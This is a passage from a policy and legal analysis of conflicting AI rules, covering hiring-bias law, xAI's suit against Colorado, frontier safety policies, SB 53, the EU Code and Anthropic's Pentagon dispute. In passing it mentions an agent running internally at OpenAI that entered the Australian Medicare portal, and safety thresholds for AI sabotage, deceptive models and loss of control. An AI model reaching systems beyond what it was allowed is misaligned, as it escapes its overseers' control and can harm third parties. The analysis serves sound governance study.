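In August the FTC also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, which challenge practices that look neutral but hurt one group more than another without a good enough reason. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* says it does not preempt state law. But in July the agency had argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, replied that the FTC can't displace state AI laws that Congress has left alone.

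### Colorado's two laws and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, would have required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company made six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI said the law would make it abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice.

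Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

xAI's argument was broader than the law it attacked. The 2024 law was about systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. If someone asked Grok about the history of racial justice, the law had little bearing on the answer. The argument would have been stronger for an employer that used Grok to rank applicants.

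On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case before ruling on these claims. It suspended the deadlines and told xAI to request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the law or its replacement. The court also ordered Colorado not to investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling on that request, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

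The replacement, SB 26-189, came on 14 May. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) describes it as a narrower framework for automated decision-making technology. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that companies must comply from 1 January 2027. xAI may now have to show that this narrower law also forces it to change its output.

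The state's rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would get the final rules shortly before they had to follow them. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objected that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement.

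Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended. A developer shouldn't rely on the suspension, because Baker McKenzie describes the ban on investigations as covering the original act, and it is unclear whether the ban extends to the new one. Also, if Colorado adopted its final rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file its request, and the new law would already apply by then.

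### Fifty recommendations against thirty

A screening model might assess 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups and recommend 50 from the first and 30 from the second. The second group's selection rate is then 0.6 of the first's. Under the four-fifths guideline in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a substantial difference. Best Lawyers describes how earlier guidance applied this test to AI hiring tools. The guidance came from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

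The four-fifths rule is a rough screen because it ignores sample size. If one group gets five recommendations out of ten and another gets three out of ten, the ratio is also 0.6, but a gap like that could easily be chance. With 100 applicants in each group, chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 200 times. The FTC's August statement lists the rule among "suspect" methods, and ignoring sample size is a fair reason for suspicion. But that is a reason to use statistics that account for sample size, which confirm the gap in this case.

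The model could reach 0.8 by recommending ten more people from the second group. If the employer has only 80 interview slots, six people from the second group would have to replace six from the first, leaving 44 from the first group and 36 from the second.

The rules that might apply to this model differ in status as well as content.

| | Status | What it means for the 0.6 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law; applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 | The developer must look for the cause in its data and mitigate bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination |
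| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act | Law in force | If challenged, the employer must show that the tool is job-related, and it can still lose if it refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact |
| US hiring guidelines of 1978 | In effect in June 2026; a proposal to rescind them was under White House review by October | The employer should produce a study showing that the tool predicts job performance |
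| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Law; applies from 1 January 2027, with rules in draft in October | The state's rules include human review of decisions |
| Order on neutral models | Binds federal agencies | Nothing, unless an agency buys a language model for the task |
| FTC's accuracy statement | Proposal | The developer should disclose any aim that competes with accuracy |

The crudest correction is to add points to every applicant in the second group. Title VII has prohibited this since 1991, when Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. EU equality law would normally treat it as direct discrimination, with a narrow exception for positive action. So neither US nor EU law requires the kind of alteration that critics of bias rules object to most.

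A better correction addresses the cause of the disparity. Perhaps the model gives extra credit for a degree from one of 20 universities, which few people in the second group attended. Once the developer removes that feature, the model applies the same rule to every applicant and recommends 48 from the first group and 40 from the second, a ratio of 0.83.

### Whether the corrected score is untruthful

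The ratio can't show which version of the model is more accurate. If 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second would do well in the job, a perfect model would recommend exactly those people and still fail the four-fifths test. Raising the second number to 40 would mean recommending at least ten people who would do badly. But if 40 in each group would do well, the original model recommended at least ten people in the first group who would do badly and missed at least ten in the second who would do well, so correcting it would make it more accurate.

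In practice the developer has to estimate this by comparing the model's predictions with the later performance of people employers hired. If the model predicts performance equally well without the university feature, removing it doesn't suppress any truth. If its predictions get clearly worse, the developer faces a trade-off and should say so. Performance records can also be biased. When managers have rated one group unfairly, a model that reproduces their ratings will look accurate.

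The wording of the output also matters. An employer can reasonably want advice such as "Interview this person" to take fairness into account, but "This person has a 70 percent chance of performing well" is a factual claim. A developer that changed the 70 to 80 because of the applicant's ethnicity, with no evidence that the first figure was wrong, would be making a false statement.

The FTC's best argument rests on cases like that one. An employer that buys a tool advertised as finding the best candidates has a right to know if the tool also pursues another goal. The historical pictures show that developers can cause plain errors when they try to make output more diverse. These cases are a good argument for disclosure, but they don't show that correcting bias generally reduces accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination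 Laws* disputes that assumption, citing more than a decade of research on AI systems. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) adds that the FTC misunderstands how developers build these systems and what "accurate" means.

Both sides also appeal to free speech. xAI used it against Colorado, while the EFF says the FTC would judge which outputs are accurate enough. The ACLU (2026) cites OpenAI's published instructions for its models as an example of the editorial choices developers make when building a model. If such choices are protected speech, the protection limits a federal accuracy rule as much as a state bias rule. The free speech argument is less persuasive for a tool that scores job applicants, since discrimination laws have long governed hiring.

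### The Justice Department's objection to neutral corrections

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes the strictest American position. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, published on 9 June 2026, argues that the fear of disparate-impact claims pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that even a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, removing the university feature to help the second group could be illegal.

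The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven's fire department gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim.

The case supports the opinion less than it seems to. In the same judgment, the Court said that before employers give a test, they may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. New Haven, by contrast, took away results that particular people had already earned. A developer that removes a useless feature before anyone applies is like an employer designing a test. It should therefore make the correction before release and keep evidence of why the feature added nothing.

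The opinion also attacks the 1978 guidelines for requiring employers to validate their tests. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study, which a small employer could reasonably find excessive. But without some validation, nobody can tell whether a correction makes the tool more or less accurate, and the FTC says it cares about accuracy.

Employers can still lose a disparate-impact case. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises that the DOJ opinion doesn't have the force of law, and Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that private plaintiffs can still sue. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the withdrawal of the EEOC's guidelines as close, but withdrawing them would not repeal Title VII. A developer that stopped testing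 for bias because federal agencies had lost interest would leave its customers exposed to private lawsuits.

For now, Article 10, Title VII and the FTC's proposal pass the joint-compliance test, because a developer can satisfy all three by removing the feature, applying one scoring rule to everybody, validating the result and telling customers what it changed and why. If American courts adopted the Justice Department's view of neutral corrections, the law might forbid a correction in the United States that it requires in Europe. That would be a strict conflict for any developer selling the same model in both places.

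### Separate versions for separate regions

The obvious answer to such a conflict is to sell different versions, which doesn't require training two large models. The hiring-tool developer could keep one underlying model and change the features or weights that produce the final score. A chatbot developer could change the model's standing instructions or train it a little further. A version for US agencies is easier still, because the order on neutral models applies only to what they buy.

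Regional versions don't help when both rules govern the same sale. The FTC's authority extends to Colorado, so the FTC would object to a special Colorado version. In that case, the developer has to rely on disclosure or on a court's decision about which law prevails.

European and American law can also overlap in hiring. An American company might consider a US citizen for a job in Dublin, where the AI Act would apply to the hiring tool. Title VII can apply too, because it protects US citizens who work abroad for American companies. But it makes an exception where following it would break the law of the country where the person works, so the European version of the tool would probably be safer for that job.

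Each version also needs its own tests. A developer that runs 40 evaluations before each of four annual releases carries out 160 a year for one version and 480 for three. A fix that works in one version may fail in another, and engineers investigating a complaint must first find out which version the employer used. A large developer can manage this workload, but a small one might test each version less thoroughly.

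Using different versions in the US and Europe could cost more than the tests. The same person could apply for identical jobs in Denver and Dublin and get an interview in only one city. A rejected American applicant could then cite the European version in court. Under Title VII, an employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact, and a European version that predicts performance just as well would be strong evidence that such a practice exists.

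The developer should keep a single version of the model as long as one bias correction satisfies every binding rule. If it has to split the model, it should limit the difference to what the law requires, run the same tests on both versions, and tell multinational customers that scores from the two are not comparable.

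## Company safety policies against outside demands

Developers also have to reconcile outside demands with rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety policy and can rewrite it at any time. Developers that have signed the EU Code must keep the risk from their models acceptable, whatever their own policies allow. California can fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up two of its limits on military use.

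### Danger thresholds in three policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets four danger thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to create a new type. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage, for instance by manipulating how a company trains their successors. The fourth covers models that automate AI research.

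OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model rated "High" makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one rated "Critical" creates a new route. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, well above SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

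OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its policy, a model that reaches one needs stronger security and, before release, a reviewed argument that its risks are acceptable.

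The company policies cover the EU Code's four risks unevenly.

| Risk in the EU Code | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Chemical and biological thresholds | High and Critical for chemistry and biology; nuclear and radiological risks under research | Three tiers, defined mainly by biology and chemistry | Threshold |
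| Cyber offence | No threshold | High and Critical | Three tiers | Threshold |
| Loss of control | Sabotage and automated research | High and Critical for self-improvement; other autonomy under research | Three tiers, partly exploratory | Automated research; exploratory levels for deceptive models |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Removed in 2025 | Exploratory, with no tiers | Threshold |

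An empty cell doesn't mean a company has breached the Code, because the company can cover the missing risk elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, says it handles legal requirements beyond its policy in separate documents. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation looks weaker, since the document it wrote for the Code has no tiers for that risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. That may be true of political influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model, but the Code still calls for measurable tiers.

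Companies had already promised much of what the Code's drafters wanted. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it finds relevant passages from at least five companies. The comparison isn't meant to test compliance, and a matching passage doesn't show that a company did what it wrote. The paper also predates the companies' current policies. A new comparison would probably show closer matches in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote with the Code in mind, and looser ones in Anthropic's policy, which now promises less about the level of risk.

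The policies differ most in how they treat the most dangerous models. Suppose tests show that a model could enable a well-funded team of experts to design a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI would rate the model Critical, and under its framework it must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model and recommend ways for governments to detect such threats.

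Anthropic recommends stronger security than this for the industry as a whole. It thinks a developer with such a model would probably need roughly RAND's fourth level, which is meant to defend against state-backed attackers, but it doesn't promise to reach that level by itself.

### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, it committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

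Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, a complete rewrite, on 24 February. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic writes of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its reason is that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This is a better argument against stopping than against adding safeguards, because a company that stops training falls behind, while screening more requests mostly loses it money and some customers. The argument applies somewhat more to the strictest security measures, since they also slow research.

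Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on its rivals. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.

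Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and acknowledge the change publicly. It must remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and provide evidence that it is.

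Google DeepMind also wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

OpenAI intends the last condition to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets a low minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60 percent. OpenAI could drop to 61 percent and still be more protective than the rival. Any other company with the same clause could do the same, so one careless release could lower the minimum for all of them. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it relies on the marginal-risk argument, which can make a large drop in protection look harmless once attackers have an alternative.

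The release of GLM-5.3 arguably created the situation OpenAI had described, because anyone could then download a model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards. But the changes OpenAI announced in August and September tightened its safeguards.

### Acceptable risk under the Code

A signatory to the EU Code may release a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Suppose a company sets its limit at a 2 percent chance per year that someone uses its model in a catastrophic attack. With all its safeguards the chance is 1 percent, and without the most expensive one it is 3 percent.

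A rival now releases an unprotected model, which raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by any means to 10 percent. If the company drops its expensive safeguard, the chance of an attack through its own model would be 3 percent, which exceeds its limit under the Code. But the total would rise only to 10.2 percent, because most people who would misuse the company's model could have used the rival's. The company might therefore conclude that it has not meaningfully increased the overall risk.

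OpenAI can still comply with both its clause and the Code, because the clause allows it to lower its safeguards but doesn't require it to. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause. Under that framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until further measures bring the risk down.

The Code lets each company define "acceptable" for itself, so after the rival's release, the company in the example could instead raise its limit from 2 to 4 percent. It would then have to justify the new limit to the AI Office. The rival's behaviour would be a poor justification, since the Act requires each provider to mitigate the risks from its own models.

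Anthropic could run into the same problem by being candid. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some directors, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation.

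These checks are useful, and a company that used the comparison to avoid scrutiny would be worse. But the AI Office could read such a report as an admission that the risk isn't acceptable. Anthropic would then need stronger safeguards, or an argument about its own model that doesn't depend on other companies' models.

### Revisions in 2026 and the Astra test

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July. In April it clarified that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, and it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In May it changed the definition of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. It also cut the staff entitled to the fully unredacted version from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Most of these changes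 strengthen oversight, but none restores Anthropic's promise to pause development.

Anthropic (2026) publishes its policy revisions with dates and reasons, so outsiders can judge their timing as well as their content. In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stricter security standard had to stop, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic argued that the threats in question came from large numbers of users and not from a few employees who might steal a model. The argument is plausible, but a company that relaxes a standard just as it takes effect invites suspicion. It should decide what a standard covers before it knows which models will be affected.

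OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But the 2025 version was still in place on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have Critical hacking skills.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required stricter isolation and monitoring for work on Astra. Many Astra workloads stayed suspended until they could meet the new standard, while others that already met it continued. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

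Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If the August requirements count as that standard, OpenAI could continue any work that met them. If OpenAI first had to write the standard into the framework, it continued too early. The practical effect was probably close to the framework's purpose, because OpenAI stopped a lot of work at considerable sacrifice. But a company that writes the conditions for resuming work after it has reached the threshold can choose conditions it is about to meet.

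In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was working on a framework to codify this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

### How SB 53 turns a policy into a legal duty

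Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required each large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The law lists topics the framework must address, such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but the developer decides what to promise about each. The developer can change its promises later, but it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

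The duty under SB 53 applies to the document that the developer uses as its framework under that law, which may not be its best-known policy. For OpenAI, that document is the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

This separation could matter in a case like Astra's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the instruction to halt development of a Critical model. The Frontier Governance Framework, which is the legal document, says only that OpenAI may approve further development where the remaining risk is acceptable. If OpenAI ignored the instruction to halt, California would have a harder case than if both rules were in one document. The state could reply that the legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details and presents the two together as a description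 of OpenAI's practices. A court might accept that, but a developer should make clear to the public which of its promises are enforceable.

### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 makes the promises in developers' safety frameworks enforceable, which gives developers a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose one company promises to run eight named tests before every release and runs seven, while another promises "appropriate" testing and runs three. The first company has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, even though the second ran fewer tests.

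The law limits this partly by banning developers from making materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they comply with their own frameworks. The second company could be penalized for announcing that it had tested its model thoroughly. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It therefore does more to stop companies from exaggerating than to make them promise anything specific.

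Public scrutiny can catch some of the rest. GovAI compared Anthropic's rewrite with the earlier versions, and journalists, customers and potential employees can make similar comparisons. A company that has signed the EU Code also has to define measurable tiers and show its full framework to the AI Office, so someone would notice if that framework were as vague as its public policy. Neither form of pressure is certain to work, because a company may accept a week of bad publicity in exchange for years of legal flexibility.

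There is little evidence yet of how strong the incentive is. Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, as the theory would predict. But Anthropic gave a different reason, and it had already put its legal commitments in another document. The penalties are also small for such large companies, so the incentive would have to come mostly from fear of lawsuits and embarrassment.

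A developer can reasonably split its commitments between two documents, putting promises it is sure it can keep in the legal framework and more ambitious goals in a voluntary policy. Anthropic does something similar in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". This arrangement works only if the promises in the legal framework are enough to protect people when the developer misses its more ambitious goals.

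### Who signed the Code

By the start of August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole EU Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic said the Code reflected principles it already supported, such as transparency and accountability. Google warned that parts of the Code could slow AI development in Europe or expose trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that the rest of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter is the longest and most demanding of the three, so its objection was evidently not to strict rules as such.

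Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories that August either.

Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit. For example, the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. But not signing doesn't remove much uncertainty, because Meta has to work out for itself what evidence of compliance with the Act the AI Office will accept. A company that objects to particular measures would often do better to sign the chapters it can follow, as xAI did, and explain how it will meet its other duties.

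### Claude and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how a customer could use a model, a question that frontier safety policies mostly leave to a company's terms of use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the Pentagon wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

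The department held that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Commanders also need to know in advance that their tools will work. A unit that relied on Claude during an attack could not stop to ask Anthropic whether its terms covered an unexpected use. Officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, and that existing rules already restricted both.

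Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. It also argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Because of this second argument, a promise to obey the law didn't satisfy Anthropic. US agencies can buy some commercial data about Americans without a warrant. An analyst might need a week to build a profile of one person from location, browsing and purchase records, while a model could do it for a million people, and every step might be lawful. Similarly, Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limits would therefore have ruled out some uses the law allowed, even if the Pentagon had no plans for them.

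OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at the end of February. It allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes, kept control of their safeguards and said the contract included existing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The agreement gave the military the wording it wanted, but it offers less protection than Anthropic's limits where the law permits uses that those limits forbid.

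No contract could have fully satisfied both Anthropic and the department, but this was not a strict conflict between rules. No law required Anthropic to sell to the military, so it could keep its limits by giving up the contract. The Commerce Department's directive in June, by contrast, was an order with penalties. No law required Anthropic to keep its limits either. SB 53 enforces a developer's framework on catastrophic risk but does not cover its terms for military customers.

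The designation made refusal much more expensive. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy elsewhere, but the Pentagon also restricted its contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department. For example, an aerospace company that used Claude to check software for an airliner and a fighter jet would have to find another model for the fighter and either keep the two projects separate or drop Claude altogether.

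Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. The company argued that the department had acted arbitrarily, unconstitutionally and beyond its powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national security risk covered by the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the court found "ample support" for the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

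Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. Its victory in San Francisco does not cancel the designation the appeals court upheld, because the two have different legal bases.

The appeals court decided whether the department could treat Anthropic as a risk, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise. The department has a strong case for choosing suppliers that accept its terms. Its case for restricting contractors is weaker if it objects only to two openly stated limits, and stronger if it has reason to fear that Claude might fail or refuse during an operation.

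A developer that sells to a military can use its first contract to reduce the military's fear of losing a tool in the middle of an operation. The contract should state the prohibited uses, name who decides disputed cases, and guarantee service for a fixed period if either side wants to leave. Six months of guaranteed service, for example, would give the military time to move to another supplier, and the developer would not have to drop its limits in the meantime.

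## Rules for deciding which standard comes first

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because no law required it to sell to the military. A developer that can't refuse either of two conflicting demands needs a rule for deciding which to put first. Several rules are available, but each works in only some of the eight cases.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | Kind | Force of the rules | What the developer can and can't reverse |
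|---|---|---|---|
| ISO certificate and AI Act | Gap | Voluntary standard; binding law | It can retrain a biased tool, but can't give back missed interviews |
| Incident reports | Gap, with some duplication | Binding laws; voluntary Code | It can correct an early report, but can't undo a late warning |
| Red-team findings | Tension | SB 53 is binding; the Code and NIST's guidance are voluntary | It can publish withheld details later, but can't retract published ones |
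| Model weights | Tension; strict conflict if China blocked a transfer that the AI Office demanded | Binding AI Act; voluntary Code, company policies and a US preference for openness | It can release weights later, but can't recall them |
| Foreign testers | Tension; strict conflict if the AI Office had demanded access during a US export order | One binding order; several requests and voluntary arrangements | It can reopen access, but can't run a pre-release test after release |
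| Restricted tests and records | Tension; strict conflict if a standard required testers to generate abuse images | Binding criminal, secrecy and privacy laws; mostly voluntary safety guidance | It can test later with authorisation, but can't recall leaked weapons data or recover deleted logs |
| Bias and neutrality | Tension; strict conflict if US courts rejected neutral corrections | Binding discrimination laws; US proposals and orders to agencies | It can revise its scoring, but can't undo past rejections |
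| Company policies | Tension | Company policy, partly enforceable under SB 53; a customer's demands | It can renegotiate a contract, but can't undo harm from a use it allowed |

Developers in these cases mostly had to decide how far to go beyond the legal minimum. None faced two binding rules that it couldn't obey together. The strict conflicts in the table all depend on a step that no authority had taken by December 2026.

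A developer that is unsure whether to disclose something should avoid the mistake it can't undo. It can't take back published weights or dangerous test details, so it should wait before releasing them. It should send an incident report without delay, because a victim can't recover the time it could have spent protecting itself.

### Law before voluntary guidance

Putting law ahead of voluntary guidance settles more of the cases than any other rule. The hiring-tool company has to fix its biased tool even though its ISO certificate doesn't require this. A tester without a legal defence can't generate abuse images, even if a safety protocol recommends it. Anthropic was right to put the Commerce Department's June directive ahead of its voluntary testing arrangements.

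A law that permits something doesn't outrank a policy that forbids it. For example, the AI Act allows developers to publish model weights, but a company can keep them private under its own policy without breaking the law. Guidance can also become law. SB 53 turned some promises that AI companies had made into legal duties, so a developer has to check whether a document is legally binding on the day it decides.

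The rule doesn't determine which standard comes first when both are binding or both are voluntary. In September, for example, the White House's request and the UK institute's testing arrangement were both voluntary.

### Where "strictest" has a meaning

A developer could follow the strictest rule everywhere. One rule is stricter than another if every action that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. When two deadlines start at the same time, the shorter one is stricter, so an incident report that meets the 72-hour limit also meets the 15-day limit. Compute thresholds work the same way because a company that tests every model above 10^25 operations has also tested every model above 10^26.

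"Strictest" has no clear meaning when one rule requires disclosure and another requires withholding. The biology finding described earlier had five layers, from the existence of the test to the model's dangerous output. Suppose one rule required the developer to publish at least the first three layers and another allowed it to publish at most three. Neither rule is stricter, because each permits actions the other forbids, but the developer can satisfy both by publishing exactly the first three. If the first rule required four layers, the developer could not satisfy both and would face a strict conflict.

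Misuse monitoring gives a developer a reason to keep stored conversations for some minimum time, while privacy law limits the maximum. Bias rules can't be compared on a single scale, since one might set a ratio between groups and another might restrict how the developer reaches it.

People who look for the "strictest" rule in such cases may choose secrecy because it feels cautious. But secrecy can also do harm by hiding unfavorable evidence. METR's October review found that the examples Anthropic withheld would have made its monitoring look weaker.

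### Higher, later and more specific rules

Lawyers' usual rules for resolving conflicts between laws work well within one legal system. A later law overrides an earlier one from the same legislature, which is how the Digital Omnibus changed the dates in the AI Act. A specific rule overrides a general one, so the EU's permission to use sensitive data to find bias prevails over its general ban on processing such data.

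These tie-breakers don't work between jurisdictions such as California and the EU. Illinois passed its law two years after the AI Act, but the later date doesn't let it override the EU's rules on incident reports, and neither legislature has authority over the other. Preferring the more specific text doesn't help either, because that text may be voluntary. The EU Code is more detailed than the American statutes, but following it doesn't excuse a developer from obeying them.

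Another option is to apply the law of the place where the developer releases its model. This suits the hiring tool, which can have one version for Dublin and another for Denver. It is less useful for open weights, which people can download almost anywhere. It also fails when harm occurs before release or without any release. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was running internally at OpenAI, and a test for abuse images can be a crime in the place where the tester runs it, even if the company never sells the model there.

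### Penalties compared

A company could rank rules by what it would pay for breaking them. *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* (Fine) lists three levels of European fines, each a share of worldwide turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. The table compares these fines with the penalties in the state laws and in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The last column assumes a company with €20 billion in turnover.

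| Rule | Maximum penalty | One first violation lasting 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited uses | 7% of turnover or €35 million | €1.4 billion |
| AI Act, most other duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million | €600 million |
| AI Act, false or misleading answers to authorities | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | €200 million |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
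| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order | $30 million, or $300 million for breaking an emergency order |

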